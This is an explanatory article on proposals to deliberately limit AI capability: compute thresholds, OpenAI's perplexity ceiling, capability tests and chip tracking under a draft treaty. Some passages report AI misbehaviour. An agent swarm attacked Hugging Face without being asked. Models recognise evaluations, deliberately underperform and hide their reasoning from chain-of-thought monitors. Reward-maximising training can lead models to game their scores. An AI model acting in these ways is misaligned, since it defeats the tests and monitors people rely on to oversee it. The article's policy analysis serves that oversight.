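# Limiting AI capability on purpose: who could enforce it and how education and other institutions would change

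## What it means to limit AI on purpose

A capability limit is any deliberate rule that keeps artificial intelligence (AI) systems less capable than they would otherwise be. Campaigners and researchers have asked for such rules since 2023, some legislators have drafted them, and in late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, proposed their own. People call most of these proposals a "pause", but they range from delaying a single model for a few weeks to permanently outlawing a whole class of machine.

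An AI model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that engineers in effect grow these systems instead of coding them line by line, and that even the developers can't see clearly how they work inside. The most expensive stage is pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Later stages shape how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, which doesn't change its parameters.

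Both activities consume computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, busy for about twelve days. Only a few companies can pay for training on that scale. Their best products are the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is far behind it now.

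### What a limit can restrict

Some proposals cap what goes into training. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty and an international agency that would have to approve large training runs. The agency would approve general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. PauseAI defines that threshold partly by inputs (10²⁵ FLOP, or a trillion parameters) and partly by expected capability. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Limits on computation are attractive because an inspector can in principle count it before a run begins, but computation is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry people.

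Another approach is to measure capability and limit it directly. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains promises that require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have capability X. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) may become relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. Their preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist,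 Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems without exceeding the limit.

Limits on research methods restrict more of what people may know and publish. PauseAI proposes restricting the publication of algorithms that make training much cheaper and of techniques that improve the performance of trained models, and it compares the enforcement to existing bans on illegal pornography. The worry is that training a dangerous model might one day cost a few thousand dollars, and counting chips would then no longer help.

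Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to limit the rate of AI progress, which he calls pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. He favours checkpoints over an open-ended stop. A model that reaches a defined level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He has also asked Congress to stop developers from using their newest models to build the next ones for 60 to 90 days, The Business Times reports in *‘Beyond our control’*. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design better AI systems and the process accelerates, but it does not by itself cap capability.

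Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposes giving up AI systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and developing "tool AI" instead. On his site, Keep the Future Human, he argues that outright prohibitions mostly need international agreement, because a developer can avoid a local ban by moving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic but unconvinced that tools would provide most of the benefits. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than supporters of such plans hope.

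Finally, a government can leave training alone and control release or use. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a public agency able to block or pull models that pose unacceptable risks. He compared this to the inspections that aircraft must pass, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Any rule that starts at release has a weakness, because the developer can already be using the model internally, perhaps to build its successor. By November Amodei had partly addressed this. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he now wants risk assessments to cover training and internal use, and regulators who can block the training of models that lack safeguards to match their capability. Actual proposals often combine several of these restrictions.

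### How long it lasts, and what happens to existing models

Limits also differ in how long they last. A fixed pause runs for a set time. A conditional limit ends when somebody shows that a requirement has been met. PauseAI's would last until developers know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A permanent ban ends only if it is repealed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a US bill that would impose such a ban. A conditional limit can also become permanent if its condition is never met. PauseAI grants that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and in that case it would never allow more powerful systems to be trained. How long a conditional limit lasts therefore depends heavily on who judges whether the condition has been met, and by what standard.

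Most proposals, whatever their duration, would freeze or slow new training and leave existing models in use. PauseAI's proposed ceiling at GPT-4 is well below today's products, but its proposal includes no recall of models people already have. When Anthropic postpones its next model, customers keep the current one. A school or hospital would therefore keep its AI assistant, but the assistant would stop improving.

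There are exceptions. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous deployment as well as development. At least one withdrawal has happened. Miotti wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had to disable both.

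Freezing training doesn't completely freeze capability. As PauseAI itself points out, better software around a finished model can change what it can do. Users also keep finding new applications for the models they have.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The idea of limiting AI on purpose reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a week after the release of GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others thought it was sensational and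 distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk, objected that it asked for far too little. AI companies did not pause, and they invested in larger training runs.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense. He argues that the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His own company would have had to stop, but his argument does raise the fair question of what people would do with the time during any pause.

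In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement, which instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and Miotti counts the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the supporters. The prohibition wouldn't affect any existing product, which probably helps explain why the coalition is so broad. But opponents can point out that no precise threshold separates a very capable general system from a superintelligent one, which was less of a problem for the 2023 letter.

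During 2026, calls to limit AI began to come from inside the industry. Amodei says he changed his mind in September because AI had started to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and Brockman, who published hours later, don't propose a halt either. The two companies disagree about who should decide, with OpenAI looking to standards that laboratories agree among themselves and Anthropic to legislation.

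### The case for and against

Most lists of reasons for a limit begin with loss of control. A system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never chose, and nobody could then stop it. Misuse, chiefly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, is the more familiar danger. The 2023 letter and Amodei's essays also raise job loss, for which other remedies have been proposed. Anthropic has suggested wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Barnett and his co-authors add the risk that power will concentrate in whoever controls the best systems.

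But a limit also delays whatever good the missing systems would have done. Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, considers that a very large loss. Reckless or authoritarian rivals might carry on regardless and overtake the cautious. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit could also abuse its power.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Restraint would give developers more time to work on safety. If they can't learn to make the next generation of models safe before they build it, only going slower helps, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Societies could also use the time to prepare for biological attacks, AI-powered authoritarianism and general upheaval.

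A single company can drop out of the race or "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work. Neither choice binds anyone else, and a three-month lead gives a company only three months for that work, so collective restraint is also needed. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulators, since they can approve or refuse a model without owning one, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they didn't build. He sees no neutral party that could do the same between states.

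Carlsmith also disputes the common view that rivals must race whatever the other side does, and illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If your rival is racing, you have reason to race too. But if your rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. So there are two stable outcomes, in which both race or both hold back, and which one they reach depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

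Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast a year of waiting would reduce the danger, which nobody has measured. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would abolish both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two you count. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive in a 2026 analysis, and arrived at much shorter delays of a few years at most.

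He takes the practical obstacles most seriously. By one estimate he cites, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might well slow during a pause, since research needs computation too, but policing ideas takes far more intrusive surveillance than policing chips. Letting development resume would also be difficult, because inspectors from rival countries would have to see a model's secrets to approve it, and those secrets could then help the illicit projects.

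He worries most that restraint could do net harm by concentrating power, especially if enforcement pushes AI development into one project or relies on one country's military supremacy. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states. A badly designed limit could provoke a backlash, or let computing power and methods build up (an overhang) and cause a sudden jump in capability when the limit ends. He concludes that the world should "build the brakes" and that an international regime could plausibly hold for a few years. He mostly pictures a series of gates, each with its own safety standard, rather than one long stop.

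### What is in force

At the start of December 2026, no government has banned superintelligence, and the clearest limits on training are ones that companies have set for themselves. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime. In the United States, Trump's executive order set up voluntary reviews of models before deployment. US export restrictions on advanced chips are mandatory, but they restrict who may buy the chips and don't limit what an American company may train with them. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to attach three bills tightening those restrictions to defence legislation that must pass before the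 end of the year.

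## Where the limit is set and why it drifts

To enforce a limit, somebody has to turn it into a number or a test that works the same way for every developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes two compute thresholds. States would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

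### A ban that starts below existing models

Developers passed the upper threshold some time ago. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download from OpenAI. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times the limit. PauseAI's proposed limit of 10²⁵ is ten times higher, but still below those estimates for GPT-4.

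Under the treaty, people could keep using DeepSeek-R1, but nobody could legally repeat the training run that produced it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will by then be better, perhaps much better, than one trained with the same amount today. They accept that the world would give up some useful capabilities as a result of the low limit.

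A much higher limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, would have stopped few of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, even though they are far more capable than GPT-4. Most of them took less compute than that, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures that the company disclosed in December.

### How fast the line moves

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of r every year. After n years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would take 10²⁴ × rⁿ FLOP with today's methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60.

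| Years from now | Worth of a 10²⁴ run in today's FLOP, r = 3 | Worth of a 10²⁴ run in today's FLOP, r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10³² |

At the slow rate, it takes a little over four years for the largest legal run to match what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. At the fast rate, it takes between thirteen and fourteen months. An approved developer could then train a model about as good as most of the 2026 Claude models, or better, without breaking the treaty. The monitoring threshold is a hundred times lower than the ban and drifts at the same rate, so on those same dates a run that nobody has to report achieves as much as the largest run the treaty allowed on its first day.

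Regulators could keep the limit from drifting by dividing the threshold by r each year. After two years, the ban would start at about 10²³ FLOP at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²⁰ at the fast one, which is far below the original monitoring threshold. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the slow-rate figure in about eighty days and the fast-rate figure in less than five hours. Barnett warns that a single consumer chip might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and that limits on computation would probably become unworkable then. He therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.

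Much of the twentyfold disagreement about r comes from measuring different things. The lower estimates are based on how much computation a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy. They include the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year. The higher estimates are based on how much computation a model needs to reach a given score on tests of ability, so they also include improvements in the later stages of training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is much better at solving problems. Some of that improvement came from using more computation in later training, though, so not all of it is due to better methods.

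The estimate also depends on whose progress it describes. Reaching a level of capability for the first time is expensive, but a latecomer can do it for far less by reading the published methods, using better data and even training on the answers of a stronger model. The rate at which latecomers catch up is more relevant to a limit, because the worry is that somebody will cheaply reproduce a level that others have already reached.

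Either rate could change. Sixtyfold progress a year for three years would mean a 216,000-fold saving, which is hard to believe as a forecast, and a treaty that made experiments scarce would presumably slow progress. But OpenAI's chief scientist thinks that AI-driven research could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A treaty threshold drafted today has to allow for progress slowing down or speeding up, which a fixed number can't do.

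### More capability from the same model

A finished model can also do more if it runs for longer. The simplest method is to let it try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 92% for fifty attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the answer is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a program meant to break into a computer.

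Reasoning models instead use the extra time to work through a problem in many written steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. OpenAI's charts for two of them, o1 and o3, plot the score on an axis where each equal step multiplies the amount of computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated guessing can produce a similar line, so the charts alone can't show how much better o1 is than guessing. The article tentatively suggests that o1 is better. Either way, a threshold on training computation doesn't account for the gain from extra computation at the time of answering.

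This loophole may be smaller than it seems. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, it may need a large cluster of chips that inspectors are already watching. If a modest amount is enough, governments would have to monitor inference too, and far more people run inference than train frontier models.

One response is to limit the total computation that a company uses to improve AI, instead of the computation in single runs. The total would include failed experiments and the small runs that lead up to a large one, so the limit could also slow the improvement in methods. But regulators would then need a definition of which work counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply without much disagreement and that still works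 when companies relabel their projects to escape it. The simplest would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and outside use of the models, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This is reasonable for bookkeeping, but an idea tested on a few chips can make every later training run cheaper. A spending limit would slow the drift but couldn't be relied on to stop it.

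### Testing what a model can do

UA.News reports that Amodei sees two ways to write pacing into law. Congress could cap the computing power companies use to increase capability, or it could prohibit them from training and deploying models that reach a certain level of capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second and wants a regulator to set the levels. The same amount of computation produces more capability every year, and a capability test would account for that automatically.

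His proposed tests focus on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. A tester might ask whether the model can break into a well-defended network or guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), is most concerned about AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. According to IT之家, he would add tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and would track how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests a broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

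A legal trigger would have to specify the test conditions as well as the task. Under a rule that forbids a 50% success rate, a model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts would pass if the tester allowed one attempt, but fail if the tester allowed fifty. Tools and later software improvements make a similar difference. The regulator would have to estimate how much effort a determined user is likely to make, and put at least that much into the test.

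Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also become saturated, meaning that models answer nearly all the questions correctly and the scores no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Pachocki believes that the available benchmarks were largely saturated by the time GPT-4 arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Saturation doesn't rule out a trigger at one fixed level, since the regulator only needs to know whether a model has reached that level. A series of rising limits is more difficult, because somebody has to devise a harder test for each new level before the models that could pass it exist.

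A more serious difficulty is that the tests mostly come after training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that developers often find out what a new model can do only after building it. A regulator can still block its release. But Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, and that its owner may be unable to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this risk, as long as capability doesn't jump between tests.

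The model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave better than usual or deliberately score badly. In arguing for shared limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects models to notice evaluations more often and present auditing methods to get worse, according to Free Press Journal. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, its small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, the larger Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, IT之家 reports. Larger models may really behave better, but Kaplan cautions that they are also better at recognising evaluations, so part of the improvement could appear only during tests.

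Tests are better at showing that a model exceeds a capability limit than at showing that it stays within one. If a model completes a dangerous task, the tester knows that it can, but if it fails, the model may be weak, the test may be badly designed or the model may be holding back. A law that allows every model unless a test shows that it is dangerous therefore depends on tests that can detect when a model is holding back, whereas a law that requires developers to show that a model is safe puts the burden of that uncertainty on them.

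### OpenAI's flexible ceiling

Altman and Brockman's ceiling on superintelligence would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because they think such a system could still slip beyond human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a second principle, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman calls the ceiling a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot.

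The unit of measurement is one of those details. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. In practice researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L. Lower values mean better prediction, so a ceiling on intelligence would be a minimum permitted loss.

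OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of a model at 0.70 would be equivalent to a choice among 2.0. An apparently small drop on this scale has accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and he has not set a first limit.

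Perplexity does have an advantage over FLOP. If better methods produce a better predictor from the same computation, the loss falls, so the threshold doesn't drift for that reason. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes thinks it is much better than computation alone for this reason (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models). Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Some of the figures that Anthropic compiled for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports them, show how much this omits:

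| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. The index is a version of Epoch's that Anthropic uses internally, so another company might dispute the exact scores, but the gap between the two models is too large for a small adjustment to remove. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little while its products improved enormously. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

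Loss is hard to compare across companies partly because they use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokeniser that makes longer tokens leaves the model with more to guess each time, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but a company whose training data resembles the test text would still get a better score. A neutral body could run every model on one secret text, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

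Lower perplexity also does not always mean greater accuracy, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and is 99.9% confident in every answer, so its average loss is 0.69, almost all of it from the one mistake. The second gets eight right with 80% confidence, and its average loss is 0.50. The second model has the lower perplexity although it makes more mistakes. Under a minimum permitted loss, a developer might make a capable model overconfident to keep its measured loss above the limit. Companies have a reason to look for such tricks once their freedom to train depends on a score.

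Altman and Brockman's ceiling is relative to human intelligence, and even a perfect perplexity score wouldn't show how a model compares with people. The Vanguard USA reports that Pachocki himself lists perplexity's loose connection to actual tasks among its weaknesses. A regulator could instead compare models with human experts on particular jobs. That would work until a model beat all the experts. The comparison would then give little idea of how far ahead the model was, which is what the ceiling is meant to control.

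The condition for raising the ceiling is also vague. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Current monitors need replacing. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than earlier models when asked to. He still thinks stronger monitoring models could catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation.

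### What each kind of limit misses

The main ways of making AI more capable affect the three measures differently.

| Source of extra capability | Training FLOP | Perplexity | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Visible before the run | Visible during the run | Visible once testing begins |
| Better pretraining methods | Not visible | Visible | Visible |
| More reinforcement learning | Visible only if the total includes it | Not visible | Visible |
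| Longer inference | Not visible | Not visible | Visible if testers spend enough |
| Ability that the model conceals | Doesn't affect the count | Little effect on pretraining scores | May not be visible |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, but they come late, and a model may be able to defeat them by deliberately underperforming. Training FLOP is a crude measure, but it is available before anyone builds the model, and underperforming can't lower it. Perplexity corrects for part of the drift in FLOP but introduces a large blind spot.

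It is sensible to use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need permission and scrutiny, and capability tests to decide what happens next. The threshold can then be set well below the level suspected to be dangerous without banning every run above it. It still has to fall as methods improve, and somebody needs the authority to lower it faster than a treaty conference could. Scher and colleagues let the parties change the thresholds after their agreement takes effect. At the slow rate of progress, an annual revision would have to cut the thresholds to a third of their previous level. At the fast rate, an annual revision would come too late, because after only six months a permitted run could achieve what would previously have taken almost eight times as much compute.

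## Controlling and finding the chips

A limit on training works only if somebody knows where the world's AI chips are and what their owners are doing with them. Anyone can copy data and methods, but chips are physical and expensive, and they come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI and divided the work into three tasks. Inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, find the chips that already exist, and stop the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden training. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI companies train on.)

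### From lithography to the finished chip

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, write in Mint that shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. The forum post *AI breakout time* puts the price of a machine at about $400 million and points out that a sale of that size is much easier to trace than one of $40,000. A country that wanted to build its own machine would first have to develop cutting-edge optics and lasers, which other governments could also watch for.

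The next step is fabrication, where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative with a comparable scale or success rate. Older designs don't avoid the bottleneck. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that even Nvidia's older H200 needs the same scarce manufacturing capacity as its newer chips.

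China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, because the United States and its allies have cut off its access to parts of their own. Fithian told Nautilus that Chinese firms can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still need components from abroad. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced AI chips without EUV machines, but many are faulty and its process is about three years behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China's AI chip output was 1–4% of US output in 2025 and will be 1–2% in 2026. It doesn't expect Huawei to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

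Those percentages are more reassuring about a race than about a secret project. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a very large industry's output can still fill a data centre. Their draft treaty would therefore have inspectors follow chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and monitor memory production. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

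Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough for now. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips because the process is too large and complex. A secret factory would become more realistic if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but they argue that it would still be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would by then have to look for.

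### Sale, registration and the 16-chip rule

Finished chips leave a paper trail. Fithian points out that businesses report large equipment purchases to the tax authorities because doing so saves them money, so investigators can compare sales records with tax returns. The draft treaty would also require 14 days' notice before AI chips are moved. Inspectors would track sales between member states but normally approve them. Every member of the treaty's governing council would have to agree to transfers of chip-making equipment. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

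Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Chips would count as a cluster if they were in the same place or joined by a fast network. States would then update their register of chips at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do.

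Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would come near the limit. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because of what the chips could do without supervision. An H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. They assume 8-bit numbers and, because no training run keeps a chip fully busy, 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does 989 × 10¹² useful operations a second, and 16 of them do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

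10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Using 8-bit numbers, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. With 16-bit numbers, both times double, to about 15 days and four years. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full under the treaty, so a developer can't lower the official total by switching to them.

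Larger clusters are faster in proportion, if their owners can keep the chips equally busy.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Someone with a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks, so the treaty depends on inspectors finding clusters of that size and smaller.

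### Why hidden chips are the weak point

The research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to estimate how many a search would miss. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

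However, knowing who owns the chips isn't the same as knowing where they are. The large data centres that Epoch has catalogued house only 15% of the chips, or about three million. Epoch relies on public sources and concentrates on the biggest sites, so a government that can demand records and send inspectors should be able to locate a much larger share.

Satellites are better at finding large data centres than small ones. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size, while small ones look much like other commercial buildings. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10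 MW, whereas 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Small sites also have fewer employees who could become whistleblowers.

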